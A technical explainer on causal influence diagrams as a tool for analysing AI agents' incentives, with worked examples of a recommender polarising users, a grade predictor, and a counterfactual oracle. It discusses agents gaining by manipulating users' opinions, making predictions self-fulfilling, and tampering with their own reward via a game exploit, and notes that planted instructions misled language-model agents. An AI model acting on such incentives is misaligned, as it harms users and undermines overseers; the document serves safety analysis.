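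This makes the test possible, but the test can't show how much the belief contributes beyond its brain state, because the two always change together. Someone who thinks only the brain state has any effect would predict the same results. It is also unsettled which variables count as distinct. McDonald notes that philosophers variously use logical, metaphysical and part-whole relations to decide this, and that nobody has given a complete account.

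An analyst can usually avoid the dispute by keeping each diagram to one level. To check this, the analyst can ask whether every combination of the variables' values could occur. O₁, O₂ and S fail this check because S can't be 1 when O₁ and O₂ are both 0, so the analyst should draw either the two opinions or the score.

### Correct predictions, wrong incentives

Everitt and colleagues construct two pairs of diagrams, which show that a diagram can contain the right variables, predict every outcome correctly, and still misrepresent the agent's incentives. The numbers and stories below are invented to fit these pairs.

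In the first pair, D is a post (0 or 1), X is the user's opinion and U is clicks. Opinion has three levels, 0, 1 and 2, but no post can move it to level 2. In the true model, X = D and U = X, so the post gains clicks through opinion. The rival model has X = D and U = D, with no arrow from opinion to clicks. Under any given recommender policy, D = X = U in both models, so the joint distributions are identical.

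| | True model, U = X | Rival model, U = D |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks with D = 0 and with D = 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Clicks with D = 1 if opinion were as it is with D = 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Most clicks attainable if the recommender could choose X | 2 | 1 |

The second row tests for an instrumental control incentive. Setting opinion to the value it would have under the other post reduces clicks by one in the true model, so the incentive is present there, but changes nothing in the rival model. The third row gives the value of control, which is 2 − 1 = 1 in the true model and 0 in the rival model.

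The second pair of models concerns responses. Let Y be a user's interest, either sport (1) or music (0) with equal probability, and let X be what the user searches for. The recommender sees the search and chooses a post D. It gets 1 + X clicks if the post matches the search and none otherwise. In the true model, interest determines the search, so X = Y. The rival model reverses the arrow, so the search is random and determines the interest, with Y = X. The two models again give the same joint distribution under every policy, and the best policy in both is to match the search, which earns 1.5 clicks on average.

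If a user's interest changes from music to sport, the search and the post both change in the true model, so the decision responds to interest, whereas neither changes in the rival model. The value of control also differs. If the recommender could make every user interested in sport, it would get 2 clicks each time in the true model, a gain of 0.5, but gain nothing in the rival model.

Everitt and colleagues note that their results on the value of information don't require a causal diagram, whereas those on control and responses do. In both models, for example, seeing the search is worth 0.5 clicks. The recommender averages 1.5 clicks when it sees the search and 1 click when it doesn't, in which case its best choice is to post about sport every time. Older definitions of a causal influence diagram, by David Heckerman and Ross Shachter, accept both members of each pair.

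The analyst can't tell the members of a pair apart by trying out new policies, so something other than the policy has to change. For example, the analyst could find an event that shifts opinions while the posts stay the same, and check whether clicks change too. Knowing how the system was designed can also show which member is correct, because many arrows follow from how engineers built the agent and its objective, as Everitt and colleagues point out. Engineers know which inputs a recommender receives and what it is rewarded for, but they are much less likely to know how its users form opinions.

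### Leaving out a common cause

Requiring exogenous variables to be independent of one another assumes that no factor outside the diagram affects two variables inside it. If this assumption is false, an analysis based on the diagram can miss a real incentive or find one that does not exist.

Leaving a factor out of the diagram can hide an incentive. Suppose a recommender offers each user either a long article or a short clip. Half of the users are tired and want the clip, and the others want the article. The recommender gets one click if it offers what the user wants and none otherwise. It can see whether a user logged in late at night, which 80% of tired users and 20% of the others do. If an analyst leaves out tiredness and treats login time and users' preferences as independent, every policy appears to get an average of 0.5 clicks per user, so the recommender appears to have no incentive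 to respond to login time. In fact, it can average 0.8 clicks by offering the clip to users who log in late and the article to everyone else.

Leaving out a variable can make an incentive appear where there is none. Suppose a fifth of users are keenly interested in politics. They arrive polarised and click three times whatever they see, while the others never click. The polarising post hardens everyone's opinions, but opinions have no effect on clicks. In records from a period when the recommender showed only neutral posts, polarised users have three clicks each and the rest have none. An analyst who leaves out political interest will fit the equation U = 3O and predict that polarising posts would raise average clicks from 0.6 to 3, when the average would actually stay at 0.6.

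### How recent methods check their diagrams

Language-model agents can now draw their own CIDs. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*, had agents build a diagram of each task by calling functions that add nodes and arrows. The agent reads a text version of the diagram before it acts, and may revise the diagram after each step. In one task on a simulated phone, the user tells the agent to follow Brian's suggestion in a text message. The first diagram showed no danger. After reading the messages, which discussed a theft, the agent added the risk to the diagram and refused.

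Revising the diagram mattered most when the danger emerged during the task. With GPT-4o, a model from 2024, agents refused 80% of the high-risk phone tasks when they could revise their diagrams and 37.1% when they kept the first one. On a set of coding tasks, where the danger was usually clear from the instructions, they refused 46.9% with revision and 46.4% without it.

The only automatic check is a program that looks for structural faults such as cycles and disconnected parts. None of the four diagrams in Everitt and colleagues' pairs has either fault. The arrows come from the language model's general knowledge, which Hahm and colleagues concede may be inadequate in some fields. Two of the four models they tested, Gemini-1.5-Pro and Qwen2.5-72B, also added incorrect nodes when an attacker had planted instructions in what the agent read. The higher refusal rates are good evidence that drawing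 a diagram makes these agents more cautious, but weak evidence that the arrows are right, since a node labelled "Privacy Violation" might prompt a refusal regardless of where its arrows pointed.

*A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (Vassend, 2026) offers a way to check whether a diagram fits the utilities that accompany it. Suppose an antibiotic matters to a patient only through symptom relief and a possible adverse reaction. Once we take both as given, a risk factor for the reaction should make no further difference to the value of giving the drug. If someone's stated utilities violate this condition, either the utilities need revising or the diagram is missing an effect.

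The condition assumes that the diagram includes every effect that any two of its variables share, which Vassend calls *value sufficiency*. For example, suppose orange juice is worth 1 to a patient and a medicine is worth 5, but together they cause a side effect worth −10. Without a node for the side effect, taking both appears to be worth 6 when it is worth −4. Vassend treats value sufficiency as a tentative assumption, to be revised if someone discovers a missing effect. The paper also proposes an algorithm that constructs influence diagrams from causal information, but any error in that information will carry over into the diagram.

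For a large system, an analyst may also want to know whether they can draw and test the diagram in pieces. Benthall and Lujan join smaller models at shared variables, which they call a *bridge*, and give a graphical test for whether one can solve the later model first. The test shows when a bridge is missing a variable. In their example, savings link a consumer's two periods, but past spending also creates habits that make later spending less satisfying. Suppose two people spend 2 and 8 in the first period, and each enters the second with savings of 4 and spends it all. If satisfaction is present spending minus half of past spending, their satisfaction in the second period is 3 and 0. Their savings are the same but their satisfaction differs, so the bridge has to include past spending too.

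According to Benthall and Lujan, one advantage of such models is that researchers can validate the components separately. But joining two models multiplies their probability distributions, which assumes that the chance events in one are independent of those in the other. Suppose one component gives a worker a 10% chance of losing their job and another gives their investments a 10% chance of crashing. The combined model puts the chance of both at 1%. If a recession causes both, and neither happens otherwise, the true figure is 10%, and testing each component separately would not reveal the error.

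## Testing whether an agent gains by controlling a variable

An analyst with a finished diagram can ask whether the recommender gains by controlling its users' opinions. This could mean that the recommender would get more clicks if it could choose those opinions directly, or that the post it actually chooses earns clicks by changing them. Everitt and colleagues give a separate test for each meaning. The tests hold different things fixed, and either can show a gain when the other shows none.

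### Value of control

The first test gives the agent a power it may not have, which is to write a new equation for a variable X. Let π stand for a policy and g for the new equation. The value of control of X is

(max over π and g of E[U | π, g]) − (max over π of E[U | π]),

where U is the agent's total utility. The first term is the most the agent could expect with the new power, and the second is the most it can expect without it.

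- **What varies:** the equation for X, and the policy, which the agent chooses afresh to suit the new equation.
- **What stays fixed:** every other equation, the distribution over settings, and the arrows. The new equation can use only X's parents and X's own exogenous variable.

Without any extra power, the recommender shows everyone the polarising post and expects 2 clicks. If it could write the equation for the later opinion O, it would make every user polarised and show the neutral post, for 3 clicks. If it could write the equation for the earlier opinion B, it would have every user arrive polarised and show the neutral post, also for 3 clicks. The value of control is therefore 1 for both variables.

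The recommender gains from controlling opinions only if its policy can also change, because the gain comes from being able to stop showing the post that puts users off. If the analyst holds the policy at "always show the polarising post", every user already ends up with O = 1, and no new equation for O or B can raise clicks above 2. The analyst would then wrongly conclude that the recommender has nothing to gain by controlling opinions.

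The result also depends on which values the model allows. Suppose the analyst added a third level of opinion, O = 2, that no post could produce. Under U = 3O − D, it would bring 6 clicks, and the value of control of O would rise from 1 to 4, even though the recommender could do nothing new.

An agent may also gain by controlling a variable because this gives it better information. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) separates this motive from direct control with the example of a system that recommends how many calories a user should eat. The system's goal is the user's fitness, and it observes a step count from a fitness tracker. Physical activity improves fitness, so the system would gain directly by controlling it. The tracker's firmware affects fitness only through the recommendation, but the system would still gain by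 improving it, because a more accurate step count would lead to a better recommendation. The system also observes an estimate of walking distance calculated from the step count. It would gain nothing by improving this estimate, which adds no information to the step count.

An agent can gain from observing a variable without gaining from controlling it. Dirty gym clothes are evidence of exercise, so the system might benefit from observing them, but dirtying the clothes in some other way wouldn't make anyone fitter.

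### The instrumental control incentive

The second test leaves the agent with the powers it has. Let c be the decision context and d an alternative decision. There is an instrumental control incentive on X in context c if, under every optimal policy,

E[U(X(D = d)) | c] ≠ E[U | c].

The left side is a nested counterfactual, in which only X takes the value it would have had under d.

- **What varies:** the value of X, and whatever X goes on to affect.
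- **What stays fixed:** the optimal policy, the setting, the context, and every effect of the decision that doesn't pass through X.

In the recommender, the only optimal policy is to show the polarising post, so the alternative is the neutral post. To test O, we give each user the opinion they would have had after the neutral post, which is B, and leave the polarising post in the equation for clicks. Clicks are then 3B − 1, which is 2 for a user who arrived polarised and −1 for anyone else, or −0.4 on average. Since −0.4 differs from 2, there is a control incentive on O.

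To test B, we give each user the earlier opinion they would have had under the neutral post. This is the opinion they already had, because no post can change what a user thought before seeing it. Expected clicks are 2 with or without this substitution, so there is no control incentive on B.

Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in *Incentives from a causal perspective*, explain the test by imagining that the agent has two copies of its decision. One copy affects the world only through the variable under test, and the other has all the remaining effects. For O, the four combinations give these expected clicks:

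| | Other copy: neutral post | Other copy: polarising post |
|---|---|---|
| Copy acting through opinion: neutral post | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| Copy acting through opinion: polarising post | 3 | 2 |

A real recommender has only one decision, so it can reach only the top-left and bottom-right cells. The total effect of switching to the polarising post is 2 − 0.6 = 1.4 clicks. We can split this effect by changing one copy of the decision at a time. The direct effect is a loss of 1 click (moving right along the top row), and the effect through opinion is a gain of 2.4 clicks (moving down the right-hand column). Changing the copies in the other order gives the same two figures, because the equation for clicks adds the contributions of D and O separately.

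The definition requires the two expectations to differ, but the change can go either way. Suppose we bring back the node for annoyance, A = D, so that U = 3O − A. If annoyance were what it would be under the neutral post, expected clicks would rise from 2 to 3, so there is a control incentive on annoyance too. The recommender doesn't annoy users in order to get clicks. The test shows only that its influence on annoyance matters to its utility, and the direction of the change shows whether that influence helps or hurts. (Whether an agent intends such an effect requires a different test.)

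An agent can also cause effects that it has no incentive to control, because they don't influence its utility. If polarised users quarrel with their families and the quarrels don't affect clicks, the recommender has no control incentive on quarrels, but its optimal policy still causes them. An analyst who wants to know what harm a system will do therefore also needs to examine variables without control incentives.

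### Pearl's natural indirect effect

Everitt and colleagues note that their test corresponds to Pearl's natural indirect effect of the decision on utility through X, taken under every optimal policy. The agent's optimal decision takes the place of the treatment. The recommender's natural indirect effect, starting from the polarising post, is −0.4 − 2 = −2.4 clicks.

Whether the test finds a control incentive can depend on its starting point. In Pearl's aspirin example, the indirect effect was 0 starting from the untreated patient. But for an agent that prescribes the drug to bring about recovery, the test starts from the treated patient. If that patient took as much aspirin as they would have taken untreated, which is none, the drug would not work and recovery would fall from 1 to 0. The agent therefore has a control incentive on aspirin, which an analyst who started from the untreated patient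 would miss.

Fixing the variable at a constant gives a different test. With the polarising post in place, holding O at 0 gives −1 clicks and holding it at 1 gives 2, but the definition requires −0.4. That would take an opinion of 0.2, which no user can have.

Setting a variable to a constant can also make an agent appear to have an incentive it lacks. In the variant where users who arrive polarised make one extra click, U = 3O − D + B, and the polarising post is still the best choice, with 2.2 clicks. The recommender has no incentive to control users' earlier opinions, B, because its choice of post doesn't change them. The correct comparison is therefore 2.2 against 2.2. Comparing constants would wrongly indicate an incentive, because setting B = 1 raises clicks to 3 and setting B = 0 lowers them to 2.

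### Why the policy must stay fixed here

The two tests treat the policy in opposite ways, so using either test's rule for the other gives wrong results. The case of cancelling routes shows the error for the control incentive. In that case, all users have B = 0 and clicks are U = O − D, so both posts earn 0 and both are optimal.

If the recommender showed the polarising post but opinion were as it would be under the neutral post, clicks would be 0 − 1 = −1. If it showed the neutral post but opinion were as it would be under the polarising post, clicks would be 1, as before. Both differ from the 0 clicks that either post actually gets, so there is a control incentive on opinion, even though neither post gets more clicks than the other.

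If the recommender chooses again after we set opinion to its value under the neutral post, it will show the neutral post and earn 0, as before, so the incentive seems to have disappeared. By choosing again, the recommender avoids the direct loss of one click, which exactly offsets its loss through opinion.

The result in this example also depends on a detail of wording. Carey and colleagues require that, for each optimal policy, *some* alternative decision changes expected utility in some context. The alternative can therefore be the neutral post when we test one policy and the polarising post when we test the other. If the same alternative had to be used for both policies, it would always match one of the two optimal decisions, and no incentive would count as present. The formula in the 2021 paper doesn't specify how to choose d, so the 2020 wording is safer for an analyst who wants to find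 routes that happen to cancel.

### Letting the recommender see the user's earlier opinion

Suppose an arrow now runs from B to D, so that the recommender observes B before it chooses. Its optimal policy is to show the polarising post to users with B = 0, for 2 clicks, and the neutral post to users with B = 1, for 3. The average rises from 2 to 2.2. There are two decision contexts, and the control incentive on O differs between them:

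| Context | Optimal post | Clicks | Clicks if O were as under the other post | Incentive on O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B = 0 | Polarising | 2 | −1 | Present |
| B = 1 | Neutral | 3 | 3 | Absent |

A user who arrives polarised stays polarised after either post, so the recommender's choice can't affect clicks through that user's opinion. An analyst who ignored the context would compare averages of 2.2 and −0.2 clicks and conclude that the incentive applies to every user.

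The definition still averages over whatever the agent does *not* observe, and the average can hide a lot of influence. Suppose users come in two equally common types that the recommender can't tell apart. Each post polarises one type and not the other, and only polarised users click, once each. Every policy then earns 0.5 clicks per user on average, and so does giving users the opinions they would have had under the other post. There is no control incentive, although the post determines every user's opinion. If the recommender could see the types, it would polarise everyone and earn 1 click per user. Giving users the opinions they would have had under the other post would reduce this to 0, so there would be a control incentive. Giving an agent more information can therefore create a control incentive even when its decisions have the same effects as before.

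### What the diagram can show by itself

Analysts often know the arrows but not the equations. Everitt and colleagues say that a diagram *admits* an incentive if at least one set of equations and probabilities that fits the diagram produces it. They prove a criterion for each test, for diagrams with one decision:

- A diagram admits positive value of control for X if and only if a directed path leads from X to a utility node in the *minimal reduction*, the diagram that remains after the analyst removes arrows from observations that can't help the agent choose.
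- A diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path leads from the decision to a utility node by way of X.

A control incentive on X requires a path from D through X to a utility node. If no path leads from D to X, then X has the same value under every decision in every setting, so replacing it with its value under d changes nothing. If no path leads from X to a utility node, changing X can't change utility. To show that a path through X is also enough, let each variable on it copy the one before and set all other variables to 0, so that U = D. The only optimal decision is then D = 1, which gives a utility of 1. If X instead had the value it takes under D = 0, utility would be 0.

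Controlling X has no value to the agent if no path leads from X to utility in the reduced diagram. Whatever equation the agent chooses for X, at least one optimal policy for the new model ignores the useless observations. Under that policy X cannot affect utility, so the agent would get the same expected utility if X kept its original equation.

Proving the converse takes two constructions, depending on whether the path from X passes through the decision. If it doesn't, let X be 0 by default and let each later variable on the path copy it, so that changing X to 1 raises utility by 1. If it does, controlling X can help by giving the agent information. In the simplest case, a hidden variable S is 1 or −1 with equal probability, the agent sees X × S before making its decision D, and its utility is D × S. If X = 0, the agent always sees 0, so its expected utility is 0 whatever it chooses. Setting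 X to 1 reveals S, so the agent can choose D = S and get a utility of 1.

In Everitt and colleagues' larger recommender diagram, every variable except the decision admits positive value of control, including users' original opinions and the system's model of those opinions. Only the influenced opinions and the clicks admit a control incentive.

To admit an incentive is not to have one, however. The four-variable recommender's diagram always admits a control incentive on O, because it contains the path D → O → U. (Here the recommender again doesn't observe B.) Whether the incentive is present depends on the share of users who arrive unpolarised:

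| Share with B = 0 | Optimal post | Expected clicks | Expected clicks if O were as under the other post | Incentive on O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Neutral | 3 | 3 | Absent |
| 0.3 | Neutral | 2.1 | 3 | Present |
| 0.8 | Polarising | 2 | −0.4 | Present |

In the middle row, the recommender would gain 0.9 clicks if opinions responded as they do to a polarising post, but the post itself would lose it one click, so it doesn't show the post. A system can therefore have a control incentive that its best policy doesn't exploit.

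Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria can't compare the strength of incentives, and their later post lists measuring an agent's degree of influence as future work. The criteria are most useful for ruling out incentives. If the diagram is correct and has no path from the decision through X to utility, the agent has no control incentive on X, whatever the equations or probabilities.

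A model can contain a control incentive on X even when the value of control for X is zero. The criteria can't show this, because any diagram that admits the incentive also admits positive value of control. The path from the decision through X to utility includes a path from X to utility. Suppose engineers make polarising posts inoffensive, so that U = 3O. The recommender shows polarising posts to everyone and gets 3 clicks, the most it could get even with complete control of opinions, so the value of control of O is 0. But if opinions were as they would be under the neutral post, clicks would fall to 0.6, so the recommender has a control incentive on O. An analyst who tested only the value of control would miss this incentive, even though the recommender polarises every user.

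### The opponent's resignation

The control incentive corrects an earlier concept, the *intervention incentive*, which Everitt and colleagues defined in 2019 as positive value of control. Carey and colleagues objected in 2020 that this definition counts events the agent can't bring about. For example, a chess program would always have an intervention incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, even if none of its moves could cause it.

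If the program's best move wins 60% of the time and a resignation by the opponent wins for certain, the value of control of resignation is 0.4 wins. But if the opponent's decision to resign doesn't depend on the program's move, replacing it with what it would have been after another move changes nothing, so there is no control incentive. The 2020 definition requires a path from the agent's decision to the variable, which the older definition did not. The 2021 paper keeps both concepts, renames the newer one "instrumental control incentive", and ties it to a particular decision context.

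The 2019 paper anticipated part of the objection. It notes that, if we take the model literally, an agent can do nothing about a variable its decisions don't affect, just as we might want gravity to be weaker but can't change it. But it adds that models only approximate reality. Certain sequences of button presses make the game *Super Mario* run arbitrary code, which an agent could in principle use to rewrite its own reward. Someone unaware of this would draw a diagram with no arrow from the agent's actions to the reward function. That diagram would have no control incentive, but the value of control would still be positive.

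The older test is therefore still useful for checking whether a diagram is missing arrows. In the recommender, B has value of control but no control incentive, which is reassuring only if the recommender never serves the same user twice. Suppose it serves the same user on two days, and the user's later opinion on the first day becomes their earlier opinion on the second. If it maximises clicks over both days, its best plan is to show the polarising post on the first day and the neutral post on the second, for 2 + 3 = 5 clicks. It now has a control incentive on the user's earlier opinion on the second day.

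The two tests also differ on Stuart Armstrong's *counterfactual oracle*, a safety proposal that the 2019 paper analyses. An ordinary question-answering system rewarded for correct answers may gain by making its own prediction come true. Suppose a company has a 10% chance of failing, but a published prediction of failure would certainly ruin it. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, predicting survival earns 0.8 on average and predicting failure earns 1, so the system will predict failure and cause it.

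Armstrong proposes flipping a coin after submitting the question. On heads, people read the answer and the reward is 0 whatever happens. On tails, nobody reads the answer, and the system receives its reward once the outcome is known. On tails the company's fate still has value of control, because guaranteeing survival would raise the expected reward from 0.8 to 1. The system therefore still has an incentive to influence the world by the 2019 definition, and that paper has to add that the system lacks the ability to do so. The definition of a control incentive already rules out such an incentive, because an unread answer can't affect the company.

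The analyst still has to draw this case with care. The 2019 paper uses one diagram for heads and another for tails, and neither has a path from the answer through the company's fate to the reward. A single diagram with a node for the coin would contain both arrows of that path, and so would admit a control incentive. Calculation shows that the incentive is absent, because the two arrows never operate on the same flip.

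### When the agent isn't the only one learning

Both tests concern a single agent whose policy is optimal for the utility in the diagram. Everitt and colleagues describe a case in which a second learner makes the control test misleading. In an *actor-critic* system, the actor chooses actions and the critic scores each one. The actor learns to get high scores, while the critic learns to predict the reward that will follow.

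Actions change the state of the environment, and the state affects the reward. But the actor's utility is the critic's score, and no path leads from the actor's action through the state to that score, so the actor has no control incentive on the state. It still behaves as if it had one. If one action leads to a state worth 1 and another to a state worth 0, a well-trained critic will score the actions 1 and 0, and the actor will choose the first. The diagram shows no control incentive because the analyst has held the critic's scores fixed, although the critic learned them from the effects being tested.

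The assumption about utility can fail as well. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, describes CID analysis as a way of finding the incentives a system already has, and instead tests whether adding an incentive changes the system's behaviour. In 240 runs with two language models on 60 tasks, describing incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on success. Changing the resources the system received raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 60% to 100%. The experiment is small and could have missed a modest effect of the prompts, but it is a reason not to draw a utility node merely because a prompt promises a reward.

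### Rewarding predicted clicks

The recommender has a control incentive on opinion only if the diagram has both arrows, D → O and O → U. Carey and colleagues observe that designers can do little about the first, since posts will affect what people think. Designers can remove the second by rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original opinions, instead of for actual clicks.

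In the four-variable recommender, a perfect model of this kind would predict 3B − D clicks. The neutral post has an expected reward of 0.6 and the polarising post −0.4, so the recommender shows the neutral post. Opinion is no longer on any path from the decision to the reward, so the recommender has no control incentive on it. It still has a control incentive on predicted clicks, which keeps it offering posts that users want. However, the change reduces actual clicks from 2 to 0.6 per user.

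The redesign works only if the predictions exclude the effects of changed opinions. If engineers train the model on past records of posts and the clicks that followed, it will predict 0.6 clicks for neutral posts and 2 for polarising ones, and the recommender will go back to polarising everyone. The diagram will still have no path from the decision through opinion to the reward, so the test will find no control incentive on opinion. Carey and colleagues warn more generally that the absence of an incentive on one variable means little in practice if another variable acts as a proxy for it, because controlling the proxy may require the same decisions.

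Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the user saw it alone. This excludes the effects of earlier posts in a series, but not a post's own effect on the user before they click. The four-variable recommender shows only one post and counts clicks after opinions have changed, so records of single posts would again give 0.6 and 2. To remove the incentive's influence there, the engineers would have to estimate how many times the user would have clicked if the post had not changed their opinion. Records of actual clicks don't contain that figure for users whose opinions the post has changed.

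## Testing what a decision responds to, including a shutdown instruction

The world also influences the agent. A university may want to know whether its grade predictor would give an applicant a different predicted grade if their race were different, and anyone who runs an AI system will want to know whether it stops when told to. An analyst can easily confuse these questions with what the agent would gain by knowing the applicant's race or the shutdown instruction.

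### Value of information and response incentives

A variable X has *value of information* if the agent could achieve higher expected utility by observing X before making decision D. Everitt and colleagues compare the agent's maximum expected utility with and without the arrow X → D in the diagram.

- **What varies:** the arrow X → D, and the policy, which the agent chooses afresh for each version.
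- **What stays fixed:** every equation, the distribution over settings, and the other arrows.

X can't be a variable that the decision affects, because the new arrow would then create a cycle.

In the recommender, observing the user's earlier opinion B raises average clicks from 2 to 2.2, so the observation is worth 0.2 clicks. An analyst who held the policy fixed at "always show the polarising post" would miss this gain, as with value of control.

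Observing more can't lower a single agent's expected utility, since the agent can ignore what it sees. *Efficient Value of Information Computation* (2013) states this rule for influence diagrams. But Everitt and colleagues warn that the rule can fail when someone else adapts. For example, if card players know that an opponent can see their cards, they may all refuse to bet.

A *response incentive* on X is present if every optimal policy responds to X. A policy responds to X if, in at least one setting, some intervention do(X = x) changes the decision.

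- **What varies:** X and whatever X affects, including the agent's observations.
- **What stays fixed:** the policy, the setting, and every other equation.

If the recommender observes B, setting B to 1 for a user who has B = 0 changes the post from polarising to neutral, so there is a response incentive on B. If the recommender doesn't observe B, there is no response incentive, although observing B would still be worth 0.2 clicks. Carey and colleagues give the example of a pilot whose altitude sensors are beyond repair. The pilot would benefit from knowing the altitude but cannot respond to it.

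The setting must stay the same in both runs because a policy may randomise. Otherwise, a recommender that picked its post by coin toss would appear to respond to everything, because the coin could land differently in each run. Requiring a response under *every* optimal policy excludes arbitrary habits. If two posts earn the same clicks, a recommender might choose between them by the day of the week, but another optimal policy ignores the day, so this response doesn't count.

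### Tracing information through the grade predictor

In Everitt and colleagues' example, a university uses a model to predict applicants' grades. An applicant's race affects which high school they attend, the school affects the quality of their education, and their education affects their grade. The model observes the high school and the applicant's gender, and its utility is the accuracy of its prediction. Gender has no effect on grades.

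Suppose, as an invented example, that two groups are the same size and an applicant attends a good school with probability 0.3 in group 0 and 0.8 in group 1. Applicants from good schools get good grades, and those from poor schools get poor grades. The predictor scores 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, so its best policy is to predict a good grade if and only if the school is good.

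Without the equations, an analyst can find out which observations might help by using *d-separation*, a test of whether information can flow between two variables once we know the values of certain others. A path for this purpose may run along arrows in either direction. Knowing the variables in a set Z blocks a path if any of the following holds:

- The path contains a chain A → W → B or a fork A ← W → B, and W is in Z.
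- The path contains a collider A → W ← B, and neither W nor anything that W affects is in Z.
- Either end of the path is in Z.

Conditioning on a collider can open a path between two variables, whereas conditioning on the middle variable of a chain or fork blocks the path. For example, two coin tosses carry no information about each other, but if we learn that they matched, we can work out either result from the other. Two variables are d-separated given a set of variables Z if Z blocks every path between them.

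An observation is *requisite* if, given the decision and the agent's other observations, it is not d-separated from the utility that the decision affects. To test the high school, we take the predicted grade and gender as known:

- The predicted grade blocks high school → predicted grade → accuracy.
- Nothing blocks high school → education → grade → accuracy.

The high school is therefore requisite. To test gender, we take the predicted grade and the high school as known:

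- The predicted grade blocks gender → predicted grade → accuracy.
- The path gender → predicted grade ← high school → education → grade → accuracy gets past the predicted grade, which is a collider there, but the high school blocks it.

Gender is therefore nonrequisite. Removing its arrow into the decision gives the *minimal reduction*, which the criterion for value of control also used. A diagram admits a response incentive on X if and only if the minimal reduction contains a directed path from X to the decision. Here the minimal reduction still contains the path race → high school → predicted grade, so the diagram admits a response incentive on race and on high school. It admits none on gender, because some optimal policy ignores gender. It also admits none on education or the actual grade, because no path leads from them to the prediction.

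For value of information, the analyst adds an arrow from X to the decision and asks whether X is requisite in the new diagram. Race is not, because the high school blocks the only path by which race could tell the predictor about grades. But if the university stops showing the predictor the high school, both results for race reverse:

| What the predictor observes | Best accuracy | Gain from also observing race | Response incentive on race |
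|---|---|---|---|
| High school and gender | 1 | 0 | Present |
| Gender only | 0.55 | 0.2 | Absent |

In the bottom row, the best policy is to predict a good grade for everyone, which is right for 55% of applicants. Given race as an input, the predictor would be right for 80% of group 1 and 70% of group 0, or 75% overall. Everitt and colleagues suggest removing the high school for this reason, but they also advise checking value of information, because the predictor could exploit a new input that correlates with race.

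The value of an observation depends on what else the agent observes. Suppose S and T are hidden coin tosses, each 1 or −1, and the agent's utility is D × T, where D is its decision. If the agent sees only S, or only the product S × T, its expected utility is 0 whatever it does. If it sees both, it can work out T and get a utility of 1. In the diagram, S × T is a collider between S and T, so S is requisite only when the agent also observes the product. Everitt and colleagues use chains of such products to prove that every requisite observation is valuable in at least one model that fits the diagram.

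### The wrong conditioning set

Nielsen and Jensen (2013, first published in 1999), in *Welldefined Decision Scenarios*, call an observed variable *required* for a decision if the best decision depends on its value in at least one model that fits the diagram. They wanted to improve on an algorithm from Ross Shachter's *Bayes-Ball* (2013, first published in 1998), which looks for observations that might be worth making. They showed that the algorithm could select a variable that affects the agent's expected utility but not which decision is best. For example, an agent that learns it will get a bonus whatever it does has no reason to decide differently.

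Under their own criterion, as Everitt and colleagues report it, an observation X counts as required only if it is d-connected to utility (that is, not d-separated from it) given *all* the decision's observations. Those observations include X itself, and by the third rule, conditioning on X blocks every path from it. Read literally, the criterion therefore implies that no observation is ever required, not even the high school, which raises the predictor's accuracy from 0.55 to 1.

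The corrected set leaves out X and adds the decision. Making only one of these changes, or leaving out the other observations as well, gives different results:

| What the analyst conditions on when testing X | High school | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| All observations, including X | Nonrequisite (wrong) | Nonrequisite |
| All observations except X | Requisite | Requisite (wrong) |
| The decision only | Requisite | Requisite (wrong) |
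| All observations except X, and the decision | Requisite | Nonrequisite |

In the second row, the open path gender → predicted grade → accuracy shows only that a prediction based on gender would affect accuracy. This makes gender seem useful, but it doesn't show that gender is informative about grades. In the third row, someone who knew the prediction and the applicant's gender might be able to infer the school, but this doesn't help the predictor, which can already see the school.

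Everitt and colleagues also find a gap in Nielsen and Jensen's proof, which infers that X is required whenever utility depends on X. For example, an observation might reveal only how much clicks will vary, without changing the average for each post. An agent that maximises expected clicks then has no use for the observation.

### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed that a decision is fair to someone if it would have been the same had they belonged to a different demographic group. In the notation used here, a policy is counterfactually fair with respect to an attribute A if

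Pr(D(A = a′) = d | c, a) = Pr(D = d | c, a)

for every decision d, every alternative value a′, and every combination of a decision context c and an actual value a that can occur.

Carey and colleagues explain how to calculate the left side. The analyst uses c and a to work out which settings the applicant might be in, sets A to a′, and then reruns the equations under the same policy. The applicant's actual school is part of c, so it helps identify the setting, but in the rerun the school takes whatever value its equation gives for the other group. The definition therefore holds the applicant's setting and the policy fixed, but not the school.

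Suppose each applicant draws a whole number from 1 to 10. Applicants in group 0 attend a good school if their number is at most 3, and those in group 1 do if it is at most 8. The predictor predicts a good grade for 30% of applicants if we set everyone's group to 0, and for 80% if we set it to 1, a shift of 0.5. But if we hold each applicant's school fixed and change the group, no prediction changes.

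The unfairness affects individual applicants. An applicant from group 0 at a poor school must have drawn a number from 4 to 10. With five of those seven numbers, the same person would have attended a good school if they had been in group 1. For a good prediction, the left side of the formula is therefore 5/7 and the right side is 0. *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022) uses this focus on individuals to distinguish counterfactual fairness from several other causal definitions, which measure discrimination across a whole group.

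*The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) describes counterfactual fairness as requiring the same outcome if the attribute had been different "and all other attributes been equal." Anyone who counted the school among those other attributes would hold it fixed, find no change in the outcome, and pass the predictor, even though it fails under the formula.

Kusner and colleagues showed that a decision can be counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute only if a directed path leads from the attribute to the decision. Everitt and colleagues prove that every optimal policy is counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute if and only if there is a response incentive on that attribute. A directed path runs from gender to the prediction, so a predictor could mark women down, but doing so would not make it more accurate. There is a response incentive on race, so any predictor that maximises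 accuracy will be unfair with respect to race.

The theorem needs care because a fair policy can still respond to the attribute. Suppose a predictor observes race and tosses a coin, predicting a good grade on heads for group 0 and on tails for group 1. Everyone has an even chance of being predicted a good grade, so the policy is fair, yet changing an applicant's group reverses the prediction for any given toss. But this policy can be optimal only if both predictions are equally good. Always making the same prediction is then also optimal, and that policy doesn't respond to race.

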